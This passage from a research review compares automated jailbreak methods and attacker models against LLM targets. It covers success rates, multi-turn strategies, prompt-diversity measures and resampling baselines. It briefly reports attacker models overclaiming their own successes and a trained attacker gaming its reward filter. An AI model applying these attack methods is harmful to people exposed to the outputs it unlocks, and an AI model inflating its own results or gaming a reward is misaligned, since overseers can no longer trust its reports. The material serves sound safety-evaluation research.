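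GPT-4o was also a poor helper in this test. It was willing to take part but wrote weak prompts. An unwilling helper and a weak one would both produce a low success rate, and Kritz and colleagues could tell them apart only by reading the logs.

DeepSeek-R1 failed in a third way. It took the harmful request as an order to carry out the task itself, and refused. It was one of the two strongest helpers in the experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, so its failure here seems to come from how it responded to one particular set of instructions. Kritz and colleagues had developed those instructions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reused them unchanged for every other model. They acknowledge that tailored instructions might improve the performance of some helpers, especially the DeepSeek and GPT models, and describe their results as a lower bound on each model's skill.

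### PAIR with three helpers

Chao and colleagues ran one of the earliest direct comparisons of helpers. They used PAIR against Vicuna-13B with each of three helpers and kept everything else the same, including the 100 JailbreakBench requests and the limit of 90 prompts per request.

| Helper | Parameters, as listed in the paper | Success rate | Average prompts per successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
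| Mixtral | 56 billion | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 was by far the largest of the three helpers but had the lowest success rate. Chao and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-3.5 had safety training the other two lacked and because its output format was harder to control. With an open model, the researchers could fix the first few characters of each answer so that the rest followed the required format, but OpenAI's interface did not allow this. GPT-3.5 also tended to invent an assessment of its earlier attempts before it had made any.

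Neither explanation involves skill at writing jailbreaks, and the format problem is partly due to the access OpenAI gave to its model. Chao and colleagues offer both as hypotheses and do not estimate how much each contributed. A tester could estimate this by counting refusals and format errors separately.

With 100 requests per helper, the 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is larger than chance would normally produce, but the nine- and ten-point gaps on either side of Vicuna are not. The paper's separate test of PAIR's instructions suggests how much results vary by chance. In that test, the unchanged version succeeded on 93% of requests instead of 88%, with the same helper and target. The paper mentions no difference in settings that would explain this.

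The helpers differed more in how many prompts they needed than in how often they succeeded. GPT-3.5 needed almost three times as many prompts per success as Mixtral, even though this average leaves out the requests GPT-3.5 failed on. The limit of 90 prompts gave GPT-3.5 time to catch up in success rate. With a limit of 20, the difference would probably have been larger.

Comparing helpers across different sets of requests can give the wrong ranking. When Mixtral and Vicuna attempted the same requests, with Vicuna as the target, Mixtral was the better helper. Against GPT-4, Mixtral succeeded on 48% of the JailbreakBench requests. Chao and colleagues also ran PAIR against GPT-4 with Vicuna as the helper, and it succeeded on 62% of 50 requests from AdvBench. Vicuna's rate was probably higher because the AdvBench requests were easier.

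The helpers in *ATTCK-R* come from one family and all cooperated, so differences in willingness should matter less. The average success rate was 76% with the 8-billion-parameter helper and 65% with the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Such a small model may have done so well because the procedure supplied much of the strategy, starting with 12 tactics from pilot experiments and adding new ones as attacks succeeded. The gain from size may also level off. The overall average was 70.6%, so if the three helpers count equally, the largest scored about 71%, less than the 8-billion-parameter one.

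### Frontier models as helpers

Kritz and colleagues tested how well the most capable closed models could attack. They first got every helper to take part, using the same preparation for each. In each cycle, the helper then planned an attack, held a multi-turn conversation with the target, and reviewed the result using a judge's report. If the attack failed, the helper kept the record of that cycle and began another.

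In early runs the helpers judged their own attacks and reported many false successes. Kritz and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge the attacks during the run and had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, check the reported successes afterwards. The helpers never saw o3's verdicts. But o3 was also one of the helpers, and the researchers did not test whether it was more lenient towards conversations it had led.

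The main experiment tested six helpers against two targets on 200 HarmBench requests. Three helpers were reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) and three were not (GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o. The best helper against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was o3, which succeeded on 60.5%.

These two figures come from different helpers and different targets, so comparing them directly reveals little about either. But 60.5% was the highest rate any helper reached against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate against that target was at most 60.5%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the helper, the success rate was therefore at least 37 points higher against GPT-4o than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

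Strong helpers are hard to compare on an easy target because they all score close to the maximum. Scale AI, which ran the study, reports that an earlier version found success rates on GPT-4o of 93% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate is within seven points of both, and part of the difference may come from changes between the two versions of the study. The same target does separate strong helpers from weak ones. In the preliminary test on 50 requests, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, never succeeded on more than 20%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on nearly all.

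The reasoning models were stronger helpers overall, and their success rates rose faster from one cycle to the next. Hagendorff and colleagues also concluded that reasoning matters, but neither study isolates its effect. Two of the three reasoning models that Kritz and colleagues used are successors of the non-reasoning models from the same company, so they are also newer and generally more capable.

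None of the helpers found a useful attack on GPT-4o in its first cycle, and most needed at least six cycles to be of much use. A test that allowed only one cycle would have given all of them a success rate near zero and made GPT-4o look very robust. By contrast, PAIR had most of its successes on the first or second prompt, but its instructions include worked examples of attacks, and the target in that experiment was Vicuna, a much weaker model. How much a helper gains from feedback depends on the target and on what the instructions already contain.

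### The best number of turns

Kritz and colleagues also varied the number of turns in the conversation, with GPT-4o as the target, and found that the best number depended on the helper. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with three turns and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with six, possibly because, in the logs, Gemini was more successful when it asked for the harmful content fairly directly, and Claude when it spread the attack over a longer conversation. With still more turns, both did worse because they drifted from the goal to other topics.

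If a laboratory fixed the length at three turns for every helper, Gemini would have its best setting and Claude would not, while six turns would reverse the advantage. The laboratory might then report that one model was the better attacker when it had only picked the length that suited that model. The same applies to any setting fixed for all helpers, such as the depth of PAIR's streams or the number of rounds in Crescendo.

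For the main experiment, Kritz and colleagues therefore gave each helper its own setting. They searched systematically for the best setting only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then used the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After smaller trials, they chose two turns for o3 and six for GPT-4.1. A newer model may not share its predecessor's best setting, so some of the newer helpers may have done worse than they could have.

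Tuning also let some helpers send more messages than others. Each helper could use up to ten cycles with each of nine strategies, so the number of turns determined how many messages it could send.

| Helper | Turns per cycle | Maximum messages per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 | 6 | 540 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro | 3 | 270 |
| o3 | 2 | 180 |

o3 was the best helper against Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite having the smallest budget, so extra chances cannot explain its lead. A tester who tunes each helper can give them all the same number of cycles or the same number of messages, but not both.

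The researchers did the tuning on the first 50 HarmBench requests, which were also part of the final 200. This overlap probably inflates the results of the helpers they tuned most carefully, but only slightly, because they chose among just a few values.

### What human-written strategies added

The first of the nine strategies told the helper to choose its own approach, and experienced red-teamers wrote the other eight. Every helper tried the strategies in the same order, for up to ten cycles each, and stopped after a success. Kritz and colleagues could therefore separate the successes each helper achieved with its own approach from those that came only after it moved on to a human-written strategy.

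The human strategies helped every helper more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o. Kritz and colleagues also report that with these strategies even the non-reasoning models could be strong attackers, good at carrying out someone else's plan. They were surprised by how much the strategies helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet attack o4-mini. A laboratory that let Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose its own approach would have underestimated how vulnerable o4-mini was to it.

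Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect. A helper that breaks 90% of requests with its own approach can gain at most ten percentage points from anything that follows. The strong helpers had little room to improve against GPT-4o but plenty against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The human strategies also came with extra attempts, because a helper that failed with its own approach in ten cycles then had up to 80 more. Suppose each cycle has an independent 2% chance of success, whatever the strategy. The chance of at least one success is then 18% after ten cycles and 84% after 90. The human strategies would appear to add 66 percentage points, although in this example they are no better than the helper's own ideas.

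Kritz and colleagues found that further cycles helped less after about ten, which suggests that repeating the same approach for 90 cycles would not have achieved as much. But the program also erased the helper's history at the start of each new strategy, and some of the gain may come from that fresh start, since a helper that has failed ten times can get stuck on its earlier ideas. To isolate the value of the strategies, a tester could compare runs that use the eight human strategies with runs that give the helper eight fresh starts using its own approach, with the same number of cycles in both.

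### Models that attack themselves

Kritz and colleagues also had each cooperating model attack a copy of itself. They measured this self-attack rate on 50 HarmBench requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes. The helpers received no human strategies and had up to ten cycles. Over 12 months of model releases, the rate rose by 28% for Claude models, 66% for Gemini models and 66% for OpenAI models.

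The researchers do not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If the original rate were 30%, for example, a rise of 66 points would give 96%, while a relative rise of 66% would give about 50%. Each model's rate is also a rough estimate because the test used only 50 requests.

Kritz and colleagues interpret the rise as a growing weakness in the models' safeguards. But in a self-attack the helper and the target are the same model, so both change when a company replaces an old model with a new one. The rate can then rise because the new model resists attacks less well, attacks better, or is more willing to attack. On the capability-gap curve, the gap in a self-attack is always zero, but two models of equal general ability can still differ in how well they write jailbreaks.

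The researchers partly accept this point, writing that a low self-attack rate could mean either that the safeguard is robust or that the model is a poor attacker. An increase in the rate is ambiguous for the same reason. If the rate was low only because the attacker was poor, it will rise when the attacker improves.

Suppose an old model writes jailbreak prompts that work on itself for 30% of requests, and its successor does the same for 70%. At least three explanations fit these results, and the only way to distinguish them is to test each model's prompts on the other. The figures below are invented.

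| What changed | Old model attacks new model | New model attacks old model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker improved | 30% | 70% |
| Only the safeguard weakened | 70% | 30% |
| Both improved, the attacker more | 15% | 85% |

In the last row, the new model is safer than the old one against any given attacker, but its self-attack rate is more than twice as high. An evaluator who runs only self-attacks cannot rule out this possibility.

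For OpenAI, other results in the study suggest that better attackers account for at least part of the rise. GPT-4o was a willing but unskilled attacker. Its self-attack rate was much lower than those of GPT-4.1 and o3, but when Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked it, the success rate was 97.5%. GPT-4o had little room to be less robust, so its low self-attack rate must come largely from its weakness as an attacker.

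The figure for Claude also has a selection problem. Kritz and colleagues could measure self-attacks only for models that agreed to act as attackers, which excluded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they had counted its refusals as failed attacks, its rate would have been close to zero, and the rise for Claude would probably have been steeper. But the steeper rise would have come from a change in willingness to attack, and refusing to attack is a different safeguard from refusing direct requests.

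The self-attack rate does show how much someone could achieve with access to only one model. Kritz and colleagues describe the method as a "detour" around safeguards designed for direct requests. To a developer worried about that detour, it doesn't matter whether the rate rose because the model got better at attacking or worse at defending, since the same product does both. But most attackers can use more than one model, and against GPT-4o they would have done far better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with GPT-4o itself.

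## Analyses of the prompts that helpers write

A success rate shows how many prompts worked but not how much they differed. One helper may break a target with a hundred separate ideas, while another does it with a single idea in a hundred wordings. Researchers have to examine the prompts to tell these cases apart.

Perez and colleagues analyzed the questions that Gopher wrote before any further training. The prompt opened as a list of questions to ask someone, and the most common topics were work, school, family, romance and hobbies. Few such questions would lead a chatbot to give out phone numbers. When the researchers changed the opening to request questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. A tester who used only the first opening could easily have missed this weakness.

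### Measuring how varied the prompts are

The simplest measure is overlap in wording. BLEU, a score first used to evaluate machine translation, reflects how many short sequences of words in one text also occur in another. Self-BLEU uses BLEU to compare each prompt in a set with the others. Perez and colleagues scored each question by its highest overlap with any of 1,000 others, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a high score means a repetitive helper.

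A second measure compares meaning. A language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The distance between two prompts is

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their embeddings

which is 0 when the arrows point the same way. Most studies report the average over all pairs of prompts.

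The third approach is to sort prompts by strategy and count the categories. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a program to match each successful prompt to the nearest of seven short strategy descriptions, or to "Other" if none was close enough.

The three approaches can give conflicting results. The table compares four harmless prompts with "Tell me a story about a cook making leek soup". The shared pairs are pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in that sentence, which is a simplified version of what BLEU counts. The distances are invented.

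| Prompt | Shared word pairs | Embedding distance | Same framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a story about a nurse making leek soup | 7 of 9 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Give me a tale in which a chef prepares soup from leeks | 1 of 11 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Tell me a story about a nurse mending a bike | 5 of 9 | 0.50 | Yes |
| How long should leeks simmer in broth? | 0 of 6 | 0.25 | No |

The prompt about a chef shares almost no wording with the original but requests the same thing in the same way, and embeddings detect the similarity. However, they place the story about a bike furthest from the original because its subject is different, even though both use the same trick. Counting the strategies in each prompt would group these two together, but it would miss any strategy that the researchers didn't think to list.

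The average distance between prompts can also hide repetition. Suppose a helper writes 100 prompts, 50 copies of one and 50 of another, and the two are 0.8 apart. About half of all pairs contain different prompts, so the average distance is about 0.4. A set of 100 different prompts, each 0.4 from every other, has about the same average.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) addressed two of these problems in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. To compare style, they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the attack's goal and compared what was left. They also penalised long prompts, because a helper could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

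None of these measures shows coverage directly, because two equally varied sets of prompts can miss different failures. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in the target's replies that most often went with offensiveness, and 37 of them did not appear in an earlier dataset of human attacks. They also listed the 100 phrases in the helper's questions that most often drew offensive replies, and 35 of those did not appear in the human dataset. The helper wrote far more questions than the people did, which probably explains part of the difference.

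### Success and variety in the experiment with Gopher

Perez and colleagues' results show the trade-off between success and variety most clearly. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique, so a higher figure means more variety. As before, α is the strength of the penalty that keeps the helper close to its starting point.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique sequences |
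|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Each step that raised the success rate also made the questions more alike. Lowering the training setting α from 0.4 to 0.35 caused the largest loss of variety, doubling the success rate and cutting the share of unique sequences almost in half. This small change was enough to make the helper write much the same question repeatedly.

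With the weakest penalty, 78% of the helper's questions contained the word "invisible", and most were versions of "what would you do if nobody could see you?" The questions drew offensive replies 42.3% of the time, but that figure mostly measured how often the helper asked about invisibility. If the developer had completely fixed that one weakness, the same questions would have drawn offensive replies at most 22% of the time.

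The trade-off was much weaker with a smaller version of Gopher as the helper. As the program favoured successful examples more strongly, the share of offensive replies rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, while self-BLEU hardly changed (32.5 to 33.7). But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%. The helper had become much cruder without becoming much more repetitive, so self-BLEU did not detect the change.

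### Why maximising reward makes a helper repeat itself

The collapse happens because the objective is to maximise the average reward. Suppose a helper can write three kinds of prompt, which succeed 50%, 48% and 45% of the time. Its success rate is about 47.7% if it uses them equally and 50% if it uses only the first. The objective therefore favours dropping the other two, although a developer would want to know about all three weaknesses.

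The usual defence is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the ideal result of training with such a penalty:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(R(x) / β)

where R(x) is the reward for prompt x and β is the strength of the penalty. Take two prompts that the original model was equally likely to write, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the trained helper writes the better one about 55 times as often. With β = 0.05, it does so about 3,000 times as often. A weak penalty leads to collapse, and a strong one leaves the helper close to a model that may be a poor attacker.

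Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, found that no strength of penalty they tried gave both high success and high variety. They add that neither part of the objective rewards a helper for trying something new. Even a helper that still chooses its words at random can keep returning to a few prompts that have already worked.

Tava followed the process in newer models, with Qwen2.5-14B as the helper and Phi-4-mini as the target. The two models took turns training, and the helper was rewarded only for success. Tava had the helper write eight prompts for each of 26 requests and measured the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request. In three runs, the trained helper kept 63%, 61% and 63% of its original variety. Over the same period, its first-attempt success rate against the original, untrained target rose by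 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

The variety of the helper's prompts narrowed late in training. In one run, variety first rose to 166% of its original level, and it did not stay clearly below 75% in any run until at least the 20th of 24 training updates. A tester who checked only the early stages would have missed the problem. All three runs used the same pair of models, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the exact percentages may not apply to other helpers.

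### Novelty rewards and relaxed constraints

Hong and colleagues' method, curiosity-driven red teaming, also rewards the helper for prompts that differ from those it has already written. One part of this reward falls as a prompt's wording overlaps more with earlier prompts, and another falls as its embedding becomes more similar to theirs. Repeating a successful prompt therefore earns less reward over time. A separate bonus encourages randomness.

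Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a very small model with 137 million parameters, as the helper and compared their new method with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the target had to continue film reviews, the new method drew about as many toxic replies as the ordinary one, but with more varied prompts. When the target had to follow instructions, the new method drew more toxic replies, perhaps because the helper explored more before settling on a strategy. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, added less variety than the novelty rewards. The bonus for randomness alone did not improve the self-BLEU score.

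The trained helper also found 196 prompts that drew replies from Llama 2 that the classifier labeled toxic, although Llama 2 had produced no toxic replies in its developer's own test. But the examples in the paper look harmless. In one, Llama 2 politely explained why a language model could not become a doctor, and the classifier rated the reply 94% likely to be toxic. At least some of these prompts seem to have exposed a weakness in the classifier, not in Llama 2.

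Novelty rewards also weaken as training goes on. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, attribute this to comparing each new prompt with the average of all earlier ones. After 10,000 prompts, one more copy of an unusual prompt hardly changes the average, so the helper can keep repeating it and still earn a high reward. DiveR-CT compares each new prompt with only the 16 most similar earlier ones, so once the helper has written an unusual prompt 16 times, another copy earns no reward for novelty of meaning.

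DiveR-CT also stops rewarding the helper more for drawing an extremely harmful reply than for drawing one just above a threshold. Once the target's replies reach the threshold on average, training can focus on variety. The table compares the methods at similar success rates, and higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity of wording | Average embedding distance |
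|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Adding any novelty reward produced most of the gain in variety of meaning. DiveR-CT's further gain was mainly in variety of wording, although its gain in meaning was larger on another measure, which estimates how many truly distinct prompts a set contains. Allowing the success rate to fall to 48.5% raised DiveR-CT's scores only to 0.84 and 0.40, so by these measures a tester would gain little variety by giving up so many successes.

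In one variant, Zhao and colleagues went back to comparing each new prompt with all the earlier ones. The average embedding distance rose because the reward was now closely tied to it, but scores on the other three diversity measures fell. A measure of variety becomes less informative once the helper has trained to improve it, so testers should also check one that was not part of the reward.

*CoFiBreak* (2026) applies a diversity reward to multi-turn jailbreaks, on the grounds that an attacker that repeats similar attacks would miss some of the ways a target fails.

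### Generated goals and repeated attempts

Beutel and colleagues split the task into two steps. First, a language model produced a varied list of goals, each with a question for judging whether it had been met. The model worked either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing set of human attacks. They then trained a helper to write attacks for those goals. In the full method, the helper made several attempts at each goal and earned a higher reward when a new attempt differed in style from the earlier ones. They multiplied the rewards for success, variety and the other aims, so the helper could not earn a high reward while ignoring one of them.

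The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the helper was a model without safety training, about the size of GPT-3.5. The table shows the results for jailbreaks. Higher scores again mean more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
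| Generated goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

A laboratory that looked only at success rate would choose ordinary reinforcement learning, even though its prompts were nearly identical. The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its prompts had about ten times the style diversity. Results varied widely between training runs, especially for the curiosity-driven method, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

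The researchers also read the prompts, and those from the curiosity-driven helper seemed "fairly uniform to the human eye", although their diversity scores were several times those of prompts from ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores are also hard to compare between papers. The curiosity-driven method has an average embedding distance of 0.08 in this study and 0.36 in the study by Zhao and colleagues, which used different models and tasks.

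Generating varied goals did not ensure that the helper pursued them. The success rates in the table come from a general content filter. When Beutel and colleagues counted how often the target did what the specific goal required, the rate was 15% for single attempts and 3% for repeated attempts. The reward combined the filter's score with a score for the goal, and the helper often learned to score well on the filter while largely ignoring the goal.

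This problem did not appear in a second experiment, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the target reads. An attack's success depended only on whether it achieved its particular goal. The trained helpers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, and their overall diversity (0.20 or 0.21) was close to the untrained helper's (0.23). The list of goals therefore added variety when the reward depended on those goals.

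### Combining requests and tactics from a collection

The newest of these remedies leaves the helper unchanged and varies its instructions. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combined requests and tactics at random and had the helper write a prompt from each combination, while the new method learns which combinations work.

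Before each attempt, the program draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network estimates how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The program uses both values to choose one combination, so kinds it has rarely tried can also be chosen. The helper, Mixtral, writes the prompt, a judge scores the target's answer, and the network is trained on the result. One setting controls how strongly the program favours combinations similar to earlier successes. The table shows 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B.

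| Selection of combinations | Successes | Different requests among them | Average similarity of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Adaptive, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Adaptive, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

With more exploration, the method found 77% more successes than random selection, and its successful prompts were about as varied as those from random selection. With less exploration, it found five times as many successes as random selection but used each successful request about four times. Its count of different requests was still higher than for random selection. Such counts favor methods with more successes, which have more chances to include something new even if they mostly repeat themselves.

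What the network learned also depended partly on the target. After training against Mistral 7B with less exploration, the program succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random selection and 45.0% after training on Llama 3 itself. Reusing selections learned from one target would therefore make another target look more robust than it is.

### Prompts that the helper never writes

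All the methods that train the helper depend on what the original helper might write. In the formula from Yun and colleagues, a prompt with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. With β = 0.1 and a maximum reward of 1, training can make a prompt at most about 22,000 times as likely. If the original helper would write a prompt once in a trillion attempts, the trained helper would write it at most about once in 45 million attempts.

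Novelty rewards don't remove the basic difficulty, because the program can only reward a prompt after the helper has written it. The helper in Tava's experiment wrote 16 prompts for each training request and learned from the differences in their success, so it learned nothing from a request if all 16 failed. At the start of training, only 39% of requests gave the helper anything to learn from. About 4% of prompts succeeded at that stage, so all 16 must have failed for most of the other requests. The helper was therefore learning least about the requests it could not yet break.

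The judge can also restrict the search. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a judge that recognised more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT began to produce prompts about cyberattacks. The helper could already write such prompts, but the old judge had not rewarded them. The other methods still produced much the same prompts with the new judge.

Generated goals and collected tactics bring in ideas from outside the helper. Beutel and colleagues could request goals that their helper would rarely choose on its own, and Zymet and colleagues used a collection of tactics devised by many people. But goals missing from the list and tactics missing from the collection are still unlikely to appear. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn tactics from scratch may find new ones. The helper must also be able to carry out an unfamiliar tactic, and may turn it into a more familiar one.

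Prompts written by helpers are likely to leave gaps in language coverage. Zymet and colleagues cite an earlier investigation in which GPT-4 refused a range of harmful requests but engaged with them after they were translated into a language with little training data. A helper that writes only in English would miss any such weakness, however varied its prompts were. The judge can also affect the result, as the earlier example of a translation attack showed.

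### Targets trained against one helper's style

If a developer uses only one helper's prompts for adversarial training, the target may learn to refuse prompts in that helper's style and little else. A second test with the same helper would then give a low attack success rate, even though another helper could still jailbreak the target easily.

Yun and colleagues compared several ways of training a helper. They collected the prompts from each method and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same target to refuse each set. They then attacked each copy with prompts from the other methods. The strongest earlier method, based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), trains a helper to write prompts with probability proportional to their reward, instead of concentrating on the best ones. Its prompts still converged on a few easy subjects. Three of those printed in the paper are requests for ways to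 find out where someone lives.

The paper's own method, Active Attacks, fine-tunes the target during the search to refuse the prompts found so far. It then resets the helper to its original state. The old prompts no longer earn a reward, so the helper has to look for other weaknesses. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on the GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet helper succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on prompts from Active Attacks.

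The two figures show that protection against one helper does not necessarily extend to another, and that it can extend in one direction but not the other. The same study reports the share of attacks each target resisted, averaged over several attack methods and four small models.

| Source of the prompts used to train the target | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
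| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The target resisted 91.0% of attacks on average, but the new helper still succeeded almost a third of the time. Novelty rewards added almost nothing to the target's resistance, which suggests that most of the extra variety in the prompts did not matter for defence.

Zhao and colleagues found a larger benefit from variety. They fine-tuned a small model on successful prompts from one of three sources: ordinary reinforcement learning, the curiosity-driven method or DiveR-CT. They then tested it on three public sets of harmful prompts. DiveR-CT's prompts gave the best protection, followed by those from the curiosity-driven method. The training data also included twice as many ordinary instructions as harmful prompts, and the model mostly kept its general ability.

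Both experiments used small open models and automatic judges, so they do not show how large the effect would be for a commercial chatbot with much broader safety training. The HarmBench result on adversarial training, described earlier, is consistent with their findings. The effect can also distort comparisons between companies. If one developer uses the same helper for safety training and for the published test, its model has already been trained on prompts in that helper's style, while a competitor's model may not have been.

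## Comparisons with attacks that need no helper

A second helper can show that a target has only learned to resist the first one's style. But two helpers may miss the same weaknesses, because language models learn from similar text and researchers often give them similar instructions. Attacks in which no language model writes the prompts tend to miss different weaknesses, so running one alongside a helper can uncover failures that the helper missed. It can also show how much of the helper's success a much cruder method would have achieved.

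### Five alternatives and their biases

The best-known gradient attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a short suffix to the harmful request and uses the target's weights to estimate which changes to the suffix would make an agreeing answer more likely. It tries a batch of these changes, keeps the best and repeats. To attack a closed model, testers have to make the suffix on an open model and hope it still works. The suffix is usually unreadable, so a filter can catch it. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that a target confused by such text may invent an answer that common judges wrongly count as a success.

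A fixed template is a prewritten text into which a program inserts each request. Templates are inexpensive and anyone can repeat the test exactly, but developers can train their models to resist the public ones. In a prompt injection example from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a standard template succeeded in 35% of cases against Llama 3.3 70B and in 5% against MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against template attacks. An automated search with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the helper succeeded in 100% of cases against Llama and 96% against MetaSecAlign. The extra training looked like a large improvement when tested with the template, but it gave almost no protection against the search.

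Best-of-N (BoN) makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sends the variants until one works. It needs no persuasion strategy, but it never disguises the subject, so a target that recognises the subject can refuse every variant. The study by Schwinn and colleagues showed that BoN is also especially prone to false successes because it relies on many attempts.

Plain resampling sends the original request repeatedly and relies on randomness in the target's answers, so the result depends heavily on the sampling temperature.

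Human testers can invent a tactic that nobody has written down, but their habits and incentives affect which attacks they try. *The Attacker Moves Second* drew its human attacks from a competition that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and deducted points for length. Long prompts were probably rarer there than among real attackers.

### Asking the same question 50 times

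Resampling is the simplest of these methods, but it can match elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but each unaltered request only one. On Llama 2 7B, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%, so the jailbreak seemed to add 57 percentage points.

Chouldechova and colleagues also made 50 attempts at each of the same 160 requests, using the unaltered wording and a very high temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Most of the 17 jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this target. The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most answers.

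A second experiment explains why a high temperature helps. The researchers used 100 other requests and drew 49 answers to each at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. The chance per answer fell for many requests, but for others it rose from almost zero to a small chance, which becomes a large one over many attempts.

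This weakens any claim for an elaborate attack based on its success over many attempts. A helper that gets the target to comply with 80% of requests within 50 attempts may have contributed little if repeating the original wording would have worked as well. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend requiring new jailbreaks to beat resampling, and suggest BoN as a harder test.

The 83% is weaker evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 was, because many of the requests were hardly harmful. Besides the doubtful requests about politics mentioned earlier, the set included questions about how adult websites charge for subscriptions and how to use adult dating apps. In some categories, 80% to 94% of requests succeeded on the first attempt on at least one target. Resampling also worked on the harmful requests that Nguyen and colleagues tried, though less well.

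### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, extended this kind of comparison to 11 attacks and five targets. Each attack could send at most 100 prompts per request, and refusals, blocked answers and trial runs all counted toward that limit. They chose calls to the target as the common measure because every attack without access to the weights has to make them, testers can count them, and companies limit them. They left out GCG because it needs the weights.

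Three of the attacks used fixed templates, one was Best-of-N (BoN), and the other seven used Qwen2.5-7B as the helper. Llama Guard 4 was the judge. The table gives success rates for six of the attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task, and CipherChat writes it in a simple cipher. ReNeLLM has the helper reword the request and places the result in a ready-made scenario.

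| Attack | Uses a helper | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average over five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | No | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| CipherChat (5 templates) | No | 84.5% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% |
| BoN | No | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| PAIR | Yes | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP | Yes | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
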